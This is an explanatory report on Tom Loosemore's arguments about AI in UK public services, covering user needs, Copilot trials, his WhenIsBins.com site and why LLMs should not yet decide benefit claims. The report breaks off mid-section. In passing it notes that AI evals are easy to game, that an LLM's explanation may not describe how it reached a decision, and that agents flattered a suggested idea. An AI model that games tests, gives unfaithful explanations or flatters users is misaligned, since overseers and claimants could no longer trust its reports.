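# Tom Loosemore on AI hype in government and public services

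## Who Tom Loosemore is and what he means by starting with user needs

Tom Loosemore helped found the Government Digital Service (GDS), the UK central government unit that built the GOV.UK website and sets standards for digital services. He is now a partner at Public Digital, a consultancy. In 2025 and 2026 he has written often about artificial intelligence in the public sector, as ministers have pressed departments to adopt it, notably through the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. He argues that AI alone will not fix a badly designed service, and that governments looking to buy AI tools pay too little attention to the AI that citizens will use to deal with public services.

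Both views are criticisms of how governments use AI and what they overlook, not of the technology itself. In *What the Cabinet Secretary's new Frontier Teams will need*, Loosemore (2026) urged civil servants to use AI to reimagine some of the mainstream services people rely on most, and said this work was long overdue. He also guessed that personal AI agents could bring as big a change as the internet did. He told officials to avoid shopping for "a chatbot here and a copilot licence there". By then he had built WhenIsBins.com, a small public service for which AI wrote all the code.

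### Career and commercial interest

Loosemore came to government from journalism and broadcasting. According to his GOV.UK biography, he was a journalist on the UK edition of the technology magazine Wired in the mid-1990s, launched the BBC's first sport website, and was responsible for the BBC's internet strategy from 2001 to 2007. In 2003 he helped found mySociety, a civic technology charity. Civic technology means online tools that help citizens deal with politicians and public bodies. He ran Channel 4's digital innovation arm before he moved to GDS.

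According to Public Digital's biography of him, Loosemore wrote the UK's first Government Digital Strategy, and conceived GOV.UK and led its creation. The site began as a prototype in 2011. *Oral evidence* (2018), from his appearance before the Science and Technology Committee that November, lists him as deputy director of GDS from 2011 to 2015, while Public Digital gives the period as five years. He worked for the Co-operative Group from 2015 to 2018. The outline of his career is not in doubt, but his two biographies differ in tone about his work there. His GOV.UK biography says he redesigned "various Co-op services", while Public Digital's says he led a "wholesale digital transformation". Both credit him with helping the UK to first place in the United Nations ranking of e-government, but in almost the same words, so one does not corroborate the other.

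Loosemore's firm, Public Digital, sells advice on the kind of reform he recommends. The opening pages of Greenway and Loosemore's *The Radical How* say that the firm helps governments with strategy, scaling up teams, and designing and delivering better services. Its clients have included the NHS and HSBC, and its *PD Newsletter #98* announced that it was helping to deliver the UK government's Test, Learn & Grow programme. A department that followed Loosemore's advice would spend less on software licences and more on research, redesign and teams, and some of that money could go to firms like his.

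Loosemore also gains if clients think AI is important. In *How Agents Show Up* (2026), he says he built WhenIsBins.com partly to show Public Digital's clients that AI changes how services are made. In Public Digital's *AI* (2023), a colleague had already named consultancies among the likely winners of the AI boom and admitted some discomfort at being a consultant. This interest doesn't make Loosemore's arguments wrong, but much of his evidence comes from client work that outsiders cannot inspect. Claims that rest on that evidence alone deserve less weight than claims that can be checked against official figures or other people's research.

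### What counts as a user need

Most of what Loosemore writes about AI is based on an idea that predates his interest in public-sector AI. The first of the ten principles in the Government Digital Service's *Design principles for digital services* was "Start with needs", explained as "user needs not government needs". *Learning about users and their needs*, part of the government's manual for service teams, defines user needs as the needs that a user has of a service and that the service must satisfy for the user to get the right outcome. A user need is therefore what a person is trying to get done when they deal with a service, and the organisation has to find it out through research rather than assume it.

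GDS tested teams on this principle. In *We need to talk about user needs*, Reichelt (2015) explained that user needs were the first thing a team had to demonstrate to meet the Digital by Default Service Assessment, the check GDS then ran on digital services. She told teams to observe and talk to users to learn what they are really trying to do and what problems they meet, and added that needs can be emotional as well as functional. Under the current *Service Standard*, teams also build quick, throwaway prototypes and study web analytics and call-centre data, because the real problem may not be the one they set out to solve.

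GOV.UK's editors write user needs in a fixed form, which they set out in *Identify user needs*. For someone who has just moved house, a need might read: as a person who has moved, I need to change my address with the public bodies that hold it, so that my letters, bills and payments reach me. The editors count changing an address as an "active" need, along with applying, paying and appealing. They are wary of verbs such as "know" and "understand", and they don't accept something as a need if the person has nothing to do as a result of understanding it.

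The government's policy aim in the same transaction is to keep accurate records, so that a council can bill the right household and the licensing agency can trace a driver. According to the manual, when a team designs a service around users' needs, more people use it and get the right outcome, so the policy succeeds at lower cost. This is easy to believe for a change of address, since both sides gain when the address is right. It is harder to believe where a department would be content for fewer people to succeed, and Loosemore argues that plenty of services quietly depend on being slow or tiresome to keep demand down. In such cases, a team that starts with user needs will conflict with the policy, or at least with the budget.

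A technical requirement differs from a user need because it specifies a solution. Suppose an official asks for an API between the council and the licensing agency. An API is an interface through which software, rather than a person, uses a service. It may well be a good idea, but a single form or a phone line might meet the same need. The Department for Education tells teams in *Understand user needs* to avoid "needs" that describe solutions or business requirements, and the Scottish Government has the same rule in *User needs*. The boundaries are not perfectly firm in practice. The Scottish example is a householder who needs to "know how to pay" a council tax bill, and GOV.UK's editors would want to question the verb "know".

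The Department for Education also warns against mistaking desires for needs, and Loosemore encountered this problem in November 2026, in an experiment where AI systems stood in for people. Readers need two more terms to follow the experiment. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that produces text or code in response to instructions. An AI agent, often built on an LLM, carries out tasks for a person, such as filling in a form, whereas a chatbot only answers questions.

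Loosemore (2026), in *User research with AI Agents to disprove a hypothesis*, wanted to know whether government should create a change-of-address service for people's AI agents to use. He based the idea on Tell Us Once, which helps bereaved people inform government of a death. He began by interviewing agents. When he suggested a directory of government services and the details each one requires, every agent replied enthusiastically, which he recognised as confirmation bias. So he wrote eight fictional house moves, worked out the ideal answers, and tested the agents on them. He then repeated the test with a sample of 20 businesses and charities, such as banks and utilities. Even agents running on the cheapest models did well enough with web search and what they had learned in training. They didn't need a directory, so he declared his hypothesis disproved.

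The test was small and odd. An agent's enthusiasm probably comes more from the wording of the question than from any wish, and Loosemore used another AI system to mark the results. The marks were for the agents' advice, so they don't show how often an agent could get the addresses changed. But he followed the procedure GDS taught for human users. He asked the agents, distrusted their answer, watched their behaviour, and did not build the thing.

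Government teams often start by asking "where could we use AI?", which conflicts with this principle because it chooses a solution before finding a problem. Public Digital's 2023 article argued that ringfenced AI budgets, AI teams and AI-centred goals reward people for adopting AI rather than for meeting user needs. Loosemore made his own version of the argument in Public Digital's *Ways of working for test and learn* (2025), which also appeared as his chapter in *Test & Learn*, a book by Sampson, Loosemore and colleagues (2025). He told organisations to be suspicious of the latest technology "innovation", to fix all the broken things first, and to measure and then reduce failure demand, meaning the extra calls and visits people make because a service did not work for them the first time.

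In the same guide, he wrote that the best way to get value from AI is to become an organisation that can try LLMs in real services, with real users, at pace and at scale, while staying alert to the possible consequences. The two pieces of advice conflict slightly. A department with a long list of broken things could put off trying an LLM forever, and an impatient one could use "at pace" to justify skipping the repairs. Loosemore does not rank them, but since he starts with user needs, he probably means that a team should pick something broken that matters to users and then test with those users whether an LLM helps to fix it.

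### His definition of "digital"

Loosemore is also known for his definition of "digital". In Public Digital's *Our definition of digital*, he recalls that he named GDS in 2011 and for several years resisted requests to define the word. On 10 May 2016 he defined it in a tweet, which Swannell reproduces in *Digital*, as applying "the culture, practices, processes & technologies of the Internet-era" in response to people's raised expectations. Later versions add "operating models" and drop "practices", but the change matters little because technology still comes last. Loosemore stresses this order when he talks about the definition, saying that organisations that get the culture, processes and business models right will make better choices of technology.

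Loosemore's definition of digital is also a causal claim, and he has extended it to AI. In Public Digital's *Updating my definition of digital* (2026), published in June, he decided that "internet era" no longer felt right because he thought the internet had become as unremarkable as electricity. He considered "AI era", "agentic era" and "intelligence era", and leaned towards the last, "at least it was this morning". He thought some of the wilder claims about AI would prove right and others wrong. His firmest claim is that AI amplifies an organisation's current ways of working, so organisations that did well out of the internet now have the best chance, while those that are bad at it become more vulnerable.

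Loosemore offers no measurements to support the amplifier claim. A cheap and capable tool could instead help most where skills are scarcest. The claim is better treated as a prediction to test against evidence from departments that have adopted AI, since his years at GDS don't settle it.

### How his writing on AI has moved

Loosemore sets out his views on his personal blog, on Public Digital's site, in the trade publication Computer Weekly, in talks and on social media. In 2025 he was mostly concerned with how organisations build and judge things. That June, he used the social network Bluesky to recommend an investigation of Amsterdam's failed attempt to score welfare fraud risk with AI. He was struck by how badly humans did the same job, and warned that people defend the status quo "at the peril of the powerless". In September he called Replit, a tool for making software with AI, very fun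 and very dangerous. In October he shared Duncan Brown's remark that AI may supply a million prototypes but getting feedback on them matters much more.

In February 2026 his attention shifted to citizens. He wrote one post about the end of friction (the time, effort and confusion involved in using a service) as a policy lever, and another predicting that AI agents would join up government before government did. By April, Computer Weekly had published his opinion piece *Flood warning* online. In it he praised some of the state's own AI work, including tools that transcribe probation officers' conversations and help to assess stroke victims rapidly. He then asked whether governments were looking at AI the wrong way round, and whether citizens' own AI might prove more transformative. He borrowed the term "agentic flooding" for the surge of claims and appeals he expected, and thought it might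 take a couple of years to arrive.

His confidence about agents has grown since. In June 2026 he still described the idea that they would affect behaviour most as "speculative rather than true today". Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the United States in September, and on 26 October Loosemore (2026) wrote in *Here be dragons* that something once conceptual was now "very real", with more than 10 million Americans signed up. He acknowledged that very few people in the UK used agents and that the possibility had excited him since his days at Wired, which may affect his forecasts of how fast they will spread. His other pieces that month were broader. *The end to governing in prose* (Loosemore, 2026) proposed redesigning how people claim what the state owes them. A week later, at Birmingham Tech Week, he gave a talk called *How to handle AI vertigo* (2026) for people dizzied by the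 sense that AI will change almost everything.

This was more a change of emphasis than of mind. In his 2025 guide he had already advised watching early adopters for signs of how a new technology alters behaviour. By November 2026 he had a framework that covered both interests. He wrote that every technology revolution brings two waves of change. In the first an organisation gets better at what it already does, and in the second it has to reinvent what it does because people's behaviour and expectations have changed. Dame Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and the UK's most senior civil servant, had just given a lecture on rewiring the state. Loosemore agreed with almost all of it but thought most of it was about the first wave, and he considers the second more important.

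## AI tools bought for services that have not been redesigned

Since January 2025, UK ministers have presented AI mainly as a way for public bodies to do their existing work faster and more cheaply. This use of AI is the first of Loosemore's two waves of change. He doubts that a department can improve a service just by buying AI tools, and the government's trials and reviews since then provide some evidence of whether he is right.

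### What ministers promised

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) for Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. It made 50 recommendations, many of them about computing power, data, skills, regulation and support for British AI companies. For the government's own use of AI, Clifford proposed an approach called "Scan, Pilot, Scale". Officials would first track what AI can do and match it to the government's biggest problems, partly by meeting vendors to hear about coming products. They would then build prototypes or buy quickly, with small sums available fast and more controls as spending grew, and publish the results. A central service with its own funding would spread the pilots that worked, in some cases nationwide.

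Kyle's department, DSIT, published the government's response, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), on the same day. Ministers said they intended to accept the recommendations on adoption in full and would start by expanding successful pilots, such as Caddy, an assistant for advice workers from the government's Incubator for AI. In the foreword, Keir Starmer, as prime minister, wrote that AI could cut NHS waiting lists through better scheduling, speed up planning applications and give frontline staff more time.

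In July 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, estimated in *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* that AI could save up to £40 billion a year. Its researchers used GPT-4, an AI model, to assess which tasks in a database of occupations AI could speed up. They concluded that AI could save about a fifth of public-sector working time, and put a monetary value on that time. The estimate covers the working hours staff might save, but not whether anyone would receive a benefit payment or a hospital appointment sooner.

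Kyle used a different number, promising a "£45bn jackpot" if the public sector got technology adoption right, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT previews 'Humphrey' AI package for civil servants in £45bn productivity drive*. That figure covers digitisation in general, so AI accounts for only part of it. Clifford's headline figure, an extra £400 billion by 2030, is for the whole economy. For office work, he cited AI assistants that free as much as 20% of an employee's time.

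In June 2026, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised the £45 billion projection in *Rewiring the state*, which lists hype as one of four barriers to digital reform. They thought such projections confuse and demoralise civil servants, who learn that over-optimism is rewarded more than honesty.

Loosemore does not appear to have commented on the plan when it came out. His later arguments are relevant, but applying them to the plan is an inference, and he might put it differently. Judged by his principle of starting with user needs, the plan's weak point is the scanning stage. Clifford wanted an AI lead for each of the government's missions, who would look for places where AI could be a solution while "considering the user needs from the outset". These leads would consider user needs, but with AI already chosen as the solution. Recommendations 31 to 46 cover how government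 finds, buys and spreads AI, and none calls for a department to redesign a service, or change its rules, before adding AI.

Other parts of the plan are close to what Loosemore recommends. Clifford wanted in-house prototyping with specialists in design and user experience, reusable open code, and APIs that would let outside companies connect their tools to government. He also urged DSIT to help public bodies "move fast and learn things". The results would depend largely on which recommendations departments took up first, and buying a tool is usually easier than assembling a team.

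The plan's aims also conflict. Clifford wanted the government to use its purchasing power both to improve public services and to build up the domestic AI industry. A contract with a British start-up can succeed as industrial policy even if it doesn't improve the service for the people who use it.

### The position in November 2026

The government has since announced more funding in several rounds. Penketh (2025), in *Tech headlines from the Spring Statement 2025*, reported a £3.25 billion Transformation Fund for reforming public services, with £42 million for three "Frontier AI Exemplars" to test and deploy AI applications. That summer's spending review added money to scale up AI in hospitals, planning and the civil service, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. However, the roadmap meant to set the government's digital priorities was delayed from summer to autumn. In August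 2026 ministers launched a competition for start-ups, announced in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). On 2 December the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two winners of a scheme to back British AI companies.

The £50 million AI fund that Loosemore mentions came with the Budget of 28 October 2026. It is small compared with the AI spending the Chancellor had announced four days earlier. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) included £165 million for biosecurity, a further £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems for risks, and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems.

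Dame Antonia Romeo gave her lecture, *Rewiring the state and the future civil service* (Romeo, 2026), at the London School of Economics two weeks after the Budget. She began with a joke about her second day as a civil servant, in 2000, when the facilities team took away her six chairs with arms and brought four without arms because they had mistaken her grade. She said that probably no one had meant to spend effort on moving furniture, but rules designed for some other purpose had led to it. Like Loosemore, Romeo was blaming the rules rather than the people or their equipment.

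Her main proposal was for Frontier Teams, small groups inside departments with explicit permission to rethink how public services are designed and run, including their internal processes. A Frontier Team can question whether a process should exist at all, whereas the job of the Frontier AI Exemplars of 2025 was to test and deploy AI applications. Romeo's overriding principle was "appropriate guardrails".

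Loosemore, who agreed with almost all of the lecture, said he knew from the early days of GDS how much that kind of freedom matters. He warned the teams against using it to shop for chatbots and copilot licences, "however tempting" the new fund made such purchases. (A copilot is an AI assistant inside office software, such as Microsoft's Copilot.) He wanted the teams to have shared safeguards, a mix of skills, authority to release what they build, and a duty to study how AI agents use their services, none of which a department can order as a product. He didn't discuss the fund's terms, so his remark is a prediction about how officials behave when they have money labelled "AI".

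Some evidence supports the prediction. Civil Service World's *'Make it happen, make it better, make it count'* reported that earlier in 2026 Romeo said every department was preparing a plan to increase its use of technology and AI, and that she launched a quarterly award for civil servants who use AI in innovative and responsible ways. Such plans and awards encourage departments to adopt AI, and the quickest way to show adoption is to buy a licence. But Romeo also said that departments were building their own AI engineering teams, which would leave them with less need to buy tools.

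### The argument that AI is no shortcut

Loosemore has not set out his case against bolt-on tools as a formal argument. A reconstruction might run like this:

1. A public service fails mainly because of its rules, its data and the way its organisation works.
2. An AI tool added to the service leaves all of these as they were.
3. The gain that ministers promise depends on changing them.
4. Therefore the tool cannot deliver the promised gain.

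Loosemore has made the point about organisations many times. *The Radical How*, the 2024 paper he wrote with Andrew Greenway for Public Digital, argues that government tends to make "one big bet" when it wants change, and doesn't always win. In *From method to movement*, Greenway summed up their remedy as testing and learning at scale, organising around multidisciplinary teams and focusing on outcomes. He added that the state still largely doesn't work this way. The points about rules and data are this report's additions, though Loosemore would hardly dispute the one about data, since he wants APIs and data standards among the safeguards for services built with AI.

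Loosemore's amplifier claim is close to the view that a tool leaves things as they were, and is if anything more pessimistic. The premise about what the promised gain depends on is also added, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. "Cannot" is also stronger than his own position that AI will not repair services by itself.

The argument is most open to challenge at the supplied step. Suppose a council takes 40 days to decide on an application for a disabled parking permit. A caseworker spends two hours on it, and the file waits for the rest of the time. An AI tool then cuts the two hours to one. If the file was waiting for a free caseworker, the same staff can now decide about twice as many cases, and the queue shrinks without any redesign of the service. If it was waiting for a doctor's letter or a record from another organisation, the applicant gets an answer only one hour sooner.

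An AI tool can help a lot when a service is short of staff time, but very little when the delays come from the service's rules or data. Most services probably have both problems. Before buying anything, a department needs to find out what is delaying its cases, which is the kind of research Loosemore wants teams to do first.

### Trials of office assistants

From 30 September to 31 December 2024, GDS ran a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 20,000 officials in 12 UK government organisations. They used it to draft documents, summarise meetings, search for information and write emails. In GDS's June 2025 report, users said they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it.

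A standard civil service day is 7 hours 24 minutes, so 26 minutes is about 6% of it. That saving is useful and would add up to many hours across a large department, but it is less than a third of the 20% that Clifford gave as the upper end for AI assistants, or of the fifth of working time on which the Tony Blair Institute based its £40 billion figure. The 26 minutes also came from users' own estimates. People who like a tool may overestimate how much time it saves them, and few people can say how long an email would have taken without help.

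The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at what happened to the time saved, using diaries, interviews and observed tasks as well as a survey. It gave out 1,000 Copilot licences between October and December 2024, mostly to volunteers. Among users, 72% were satisfied or very satisfied with the tool. In the observed tasks, people with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than people without it. They made slides faster but worse, and they analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive.

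Critics of AI purchases like to quote this result. The department didn't show a productivity gain, but that doesn't mean there was none. Productivity wasn't a main aim of the evaluation, and the evaluators collected little data on it. Three months is also a short time for saved minutes to produce results a manager could measure.

Both trials are also old by AI standards. Models have improved so much since late 2024 that the spreadsheet result in particular is probably out of date. The question of where the saved time goes still matters. An official who finishes a briefing 26 minutes early can't use those minutes to shorten a queue in another team unless somebody reorganises the work to allow it.

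Neither trial directly tests Loosemore's claim that redesign has to come first. Copilot is a general office tool, and most of its users were not running a service for the public. A direct test would give the same tool to two sets of offices handling the same kind of claim, only one of which had already redesigned the process, and compare how long claimants waited and how many got the right decision. Without such a comparison, Loosemore's view is plausible but unproven.

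### Old systems and poor data

The evidence is stronger on data. A legacy system is old technology that an organisation still depends on but finds costly, risky or difficult to change. An AI tool needs to read the records in such a system and often to update them. If the system has no API, staff must copy information out by hand, give it to the tool and copy the answer back in. The tool speeds up one step, but the copying may take as much time as the tool saves.

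On 30 January 2025, soon after the action plan appeared, MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether public spending is good value, questioned senior officials from DSIT and the Cabinet Office about this problem. The committee published the transcript as *Use of AI in Government* (2025). Its March report gave an estimate that 28% of central government systems were legacy systems in 2024. Nearly a third of the 72 highest-risk systems had no funding for repairs. The committee also cited a survey by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, in which 62% of the 87 bodies that replied saw access to good-quality data as a barrier to using AI.

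The problem remained in mid-2026, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee again named legacy systems as a barrier and found them common across the public sector. The committee saw no clear plan for achieving the government's digital vision, and thought the roadmap should have included overall measures of success. It also thought the government was "worryingly comfortable" with depending on a few large suppliers, including Microsoft. Loosemore's phrase about shopping doesn't cover this further drawback of buying licences. A department that builds its working habits around one company's assistant will find it harder to leave that company later.

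These findings support the claim that data and old technology hold services back, but they provide much less evidence about rules. The committee listed four building blocks of reform (money, people, security of information, and delivery) and four barriers (hype, legacy systems, supplier lock-in and dependence on overseas technology). Neither list includes a service's own rules. The part of the argument about rules rests mostly on the experience of people like Loosemore and Romeo.

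In its plan for a new digital centre of government, DSIT admitted in January 2025 that digital progress over the previous 15 years had been "uneven", and neither fast nor systemic enough. Those years include Loosemore's own at GDS. If the reformers could not in 15 years fix how government is organised, a minister might reasonably prefer a tool that helps a little now to a redesign that may never arrive. Loosemore and Greenway partly answer this in their paper, where they write that government has rarely tried their approach, and then generally only under exceptional leaders or in exceptional circumstances. That may be true, but a method that needs exceptional leaders is hard to recommend to every department.

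### Narrow tools that already help

Some tools work well in services that nobody has redesigned, and this is the most practical objection to the no-shortcut argument. The UK government mentions two from the Incubator for AI in its roadmap for modern digital government. Consult sorts the public's responses to consultations into themes. Extract turns old planning documents and maps into digital data. The government said in June 2025 that Extract took about three minutes to process a record that would take a person one to two hours.

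Loosemore accepts at least part of this objection, since he has praised the state's tools for probation transcripts and stroke assessment. His view of Extract, the tool for planning records, is less clear, but it is the same sort of tool and he has no obvious reason to object to it. Each tool handles a single task that takes skilled people's time and has a result they can check. A probation officer can correct a transcript, and a stroke team can act on a faster assessment because the hospital has already organised treatment around speed.

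Extract also weakens the premise that a tool leaves a service's data as it was, because its purpose is to improve that data. AI can evidently do some of the repair work that Loosemore wants done first, and it should be able to do more as models get better at reading old documents and rewriting old code. That makes "redesign first, tools later" too simple a rule, because a team might use AI to clean up its records while it rethinks its forms.

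If narrow tools for staff help, departments may simply have been buying AI for the wrong tasks. Bolton and Ainsley (2026), in *Government may need to rethink its search area in the hunt for AI savings*, argue that automating contact with citizens brings fewer improvements than departments expect, and that the savings the Treasury wants are more likely to come from back-office work. They are consultants at Baringa, a firm with an interest in how departments spend such money, so their view deserves the same caution as Loosemore's. They agree with him about chatbots, but their remedy is to choose better where to apply AI, which need not involve rethinking the service.

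Loosemore's own bin-day website also complicates his position. The UK has 361 councils that collect bins, and each publishes the dates in a slightly different way. Using AI to write the code, he built one simple service on top of all of them, without changing their systems or waiting for them to agree on a data standard. He could do this because bin dates are already public. A benefit claim also needs private records and a lawful decision, which a website built on top of existing systems cannot supply.

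## What AI can build and what it should not yet decide

WhenIsBins.com is the closest Loosemore comes to a worked example of his views on AI. LLMs helped create the site, but ordinary code answers residents' postcode queries. He wants government to build far more with AI, but for now he would keep LLMs out of decisions about benefits, tax and health.

### Building WhenIsBins.com

A resident enters a postcode and chooses an address, and WhenIsBins looks up that household's bin collection dates on the council's own website. According to the site's *Bin collection dates by postcode*, some councils publish a full calendar and others only the next collection. Residents can add the dates to a calendar, print them, or ask for an email the evening before a collection.

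Loosemore used LLMs to collect all the data and write all the code. Collecting the data presumably meant working out where to find each council's dates and how its address search works. A patient developer could do that for one council, but few would do it for all 361, and no council has a reason to do it for the others.

The LLMs worked from the GOV.UK Design System, a public library of components (ready-made parts of a page, such as buttons and error messages) and patterns (tested ways to handle common tasks, such as asking for an address). Loosemore says that people had already done most of the design and accessibility work, drawing on years of research. Much of the credit for a clear, accessible site therefore belongs to that earlier research. He built only one site, so nobody can tell how much worse the LLMs would have done without the library.

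He blames his worst mistakes on having no colleagues on the project. He had no user researcher to find out which residents have trouble learning their collection dates. He also lost several evenings to one council's odd street search, when a colleague might have told him it would lead nowhere. The lack of user research is an awkward admission for a founder of GDS, which made teams demonstrate user needs first. It also shows how AI can tempt people to skip that step, because interviewing residents may well be the slowest part of the job when one person can build a working service in his spare time.

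### Four requests for Frontier Teams

Loosemore drew on this experience when he asked, on behalf of the Frontier Teams in Romeo's lecture, for guardrails, mixed teams, authority to release, and a mandate to study agents.

Guardrails are shared standards, components and checks that keep a service safe, accessible and consistent, whoever or whatever builds it. The Design System already does this for the look and behaviour of a page. Loosemore wants equivalents for privacy, plain English, secure code, data standards, identity checks, resilience and service ownership, among other things. Some of this knowledge exists in documents written for people, such as the Service Standard and the Technology Code of Practice. He wants government's best people to turn it into platforms that AI builds on, and keep changing them. Otherwise, he warns, AI will help teams produce "lots of fast, inconsistent services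 that nobody can safely run".

For example, a rule may limit how long a service can keep personal data. If the rule is in a document, a developer has to find it, remember it and apply it correctly. If it is built into an approved data store, the store deletes the records on time whether or not the developer or the LLM has read the rule. Loosemore hopes services built with AI would follow such guardrails more faithfully than people ever did. That seems likely for rules about code and data. User research and service ownership are also on his list, but they are much harder to turn into a platform because no component can interview a claimant or take responsibility when a service fails.

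This is partly why he also asks for teams with a mix of skills. He thinks AI makes a small team dramatically faster but doesn't replace the arguments a good team has on its first day, when colleagues spot problems that one person would miss.

Loosemore explains authority to release less fully, but WhenIsBins.com shows how he used it. In October 2026 he added an experiment on agents to the live site and learned from an early visit that his first rule for spotting them was wrong. The whole study took three days, which would hardly be possible for a team that needed a board's approval for every change. A mistake would also have done little harm, since the worst result was an overflowing bin. A benefits team would need the guardrails in place before anyone gave it the same freedom.

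Of his requests, Loosemore has himself gone furthest with the fourth, to learn how agents behave. *APIs so good, AI Agents prefer them* (Loosemore, 2026) describes a feature that lets an agent ask its owner whether the bins were collected and offer to report a missed one to the council. He made it available only through the site's API, to give people a reason to let their agents identify themselves. The site's instructions tell agents that a resident who agrees to evening check-ins has not agreed to have a missed bin reported. Loosemore had no idea whether any of it would work.

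### Building with AI and running on AI

Loosemore sums up his practice as "Build with AI, run without it for now". A team builds with AI when an LLM helps write the software before release. People can then read, test and correct the code, which stays the same until somebody changes it. A service runs on AI when an LLM produces the answer each time someone uses it.

WhenIsBins.com is deterministic software, so the same input always gives the same answer. Loosemore values this because anyone can read and test the code, and he thinks trust comes from such boring reliability. For benefits, tax or health he calls this assurance "non-negotiable, not least legally". He doesn't give the legal reason, but it probably concerns appeals. If a claimant challenges a decision made by deterministic code, the department can run the case again and point to the rule that decided it. An LLM can explain its decision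 fluently, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that decision.

Deterministic software can still be wrong. The Post Office's Horizon accounting system had no LLM in it, and its faults helped to convict hundreds of innocent sub-postmasters. If an LLM misread a council's web page while building WhenIsBins.com, the finished code could give a whole street the same wrong date every week. Loosemore's argument therefore depends on people reading and testing the code. As AI writes more code than any team has time to read, teams will have to rely mostly on testing.

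It hardly matters whether code or an LLM tells a resident their bin date. There is one right answer, the council has already published it, and the resident can check what the neighbours have put out. Code is the sensible choice mainly because it is cheap and there is nothing to interpret.

A tax assessment has much higher stakes, but most of it is arithmetic on agreed figures. Two people with the same income and allowances should owe the same amount, and code can guarantee that they do. An LLM could help write the code from the legislation, and tax officials could check it against worked examples before anyone received a bill. Judgement is needed before the calculation, to settle questions such as whether somebody is really self-employed.

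Disability benefits are the hardest case. Code can check a claimant's age, but it can't weigh a doctor's letter against the claimant's own account of a bad week. An official or an LLM has to read the evidence, so this part of the service will not be deterministic either way. Loosemore's rule leaves the decision with the official for now.

Government could instead rewrite the rules so that code can apply them. Loosemore expects this to happen if the state starts making people offers based on data it already holds, and he fears that human discretion to consider someone's circumstances "may get codified away". He thinks this would be bad but is probably inevitable. Claimants whose circumstances fit the rules would get quick, consistent decisions, while everyone else would have less chance of a fair hearing.

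An LLM might also help an official without making the decision. Loosemore has praised AI tools that do this in probation and stroke care, so he can't mean that every AI tool should stay out of a working service. But a tool that only helps can still influence the decision. PROBabLE Futures (2026), a brief on LLMs in UK policing, warns that when LLMs summarise material for investigations and charging decisions, omissions and misreadings could affect how a case progresses. A prosecutor who reads only the summary can't weigh a fact that the LLM left out.

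### Inconsistent officials and better models

Comparing LLMs with deterministic code can be unfair, because people now do much of the work LLMs might take over, and two officials can read the same file and reach different decisions. Loosemore knows this, having been struck by how badly humans did in Amsterdam's welfare fraud checks. Where a decision needs judgement, an LLM only has to do better than officials.

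An LLM is also easier to test than an official. A department can give it the same claim a hundred times, or change only the claimant's name, and count how often the decision changes. But even an LLM that always gave the same answer to the same claim might treat two equally deserving claimants differently if one writes better English. And a single model could make the same mistake in every office in the country, whereas an official's bad habit affects one caseload.

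Models are improving fast, so another objection is that a rule based on today's weaknesses will soon be out of date. Loosemore allows for this by saying "for now". But a model that is better on average may be worse at a particular kind of claim, and a department that can't measure its decisions won't notice.

His reply is therefore more about government than about models. He might have more confidence in LLMs making important decisions once Whitehall is good at "forensically defining" and evaluating what a good automated decision looks like. He doesn't specify a score, a service to start with or who would judge the results. Without these details, a cautious official could keep saying "not yet" however good the models became.

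A department could test whether an LLM is ready to decide claims by giving the same past claims to the LLM and to officials. Independent experts would then mark both sets of decisions without knowing which was which. If the LLM made fewer serious mistakes for every group of claimants, the case for keeping it out of these decisions would be much weaker.

### Why evaluation suites are vital and perilous

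In July 2026 Loosemore published a post called *LLM eval suites are vital and perilous*. An eval suite is a set of test cases with defined good answers, used to judge an AI system's output. Other people who build and study evals have given reasons for both claims.

Ordinary software tests compare a result with the one correct answer, but an LLM may answer differently on every run. *Evals are not tests*, by the software firm JUXT, describes how teams instead collect cases with agreed answers and hold some back, so they can score the system on cases it has never seen. Where a script can't check the quality of an answer, a second AI model, called a judge model, marks it. The team gets a score to track over time rather than a pass or fail.

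Such a suite is vital because a model's general ability reveals little about how it handles one department's rules. In the United States, Dave Guarino built an eval for questions about food stamps. Willison (2025) wrote that models know something about this subject, but that it is full of critical details on eligibility. He noted in February 2025 that evals for such specific fields were still rare. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* likewise says there are few credible ways to measure whether AI works for the tasks government needs.

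*How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office, introduced a testing framework for public bodies. It calls for assurance in proportion to risk and warns of systems that get worse over time without anyone noticing. The framework covers how to test, but each department still has to decide what counts as a good decision on a housing or disability claim.

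A good score can persuade people to trust a system more than they should. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". It adds that researchers have repeatedly found AI evals easy to game.

Small test suites also leave a lot of uncertainty. If an LLM gets 196 of 200 test claims right, or 98%, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. For a benefit with a million claims a year, that means between about 5,000 and 50,000 wrong decisions. Even if the overall error rate is low, most decisions could be wrong for a particular group, such as people with a rare illness.

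The model answers can also be wrong. If a department takes them from its past decisions, an LLM that repeats officials' old mistakes will score well. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of LLM benchmarks, recommends that testers define exactly what they are measuring, use representative data, and analyse errors as well as counting them. It also recommends preparing for contamination, which happens when test questions end up in an LLM's training data.

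Specialists still disagree about how well evals work. Steve, who blogs about AI product management, expected in August 2026 to find a maturing practice and instead found "an argument about whether any of it works". Whitehall may therefore take some time to meet Loosemore's condition.

### The change-of-address study

In Loosemore's change-of-address study, which used his own small evaluation suite, AI agents praised the idea of a directory but did well enough without one. He interviewed four agents: Meta's Muse, Claude's Duet, Instinct, and the open-source Openclaw.

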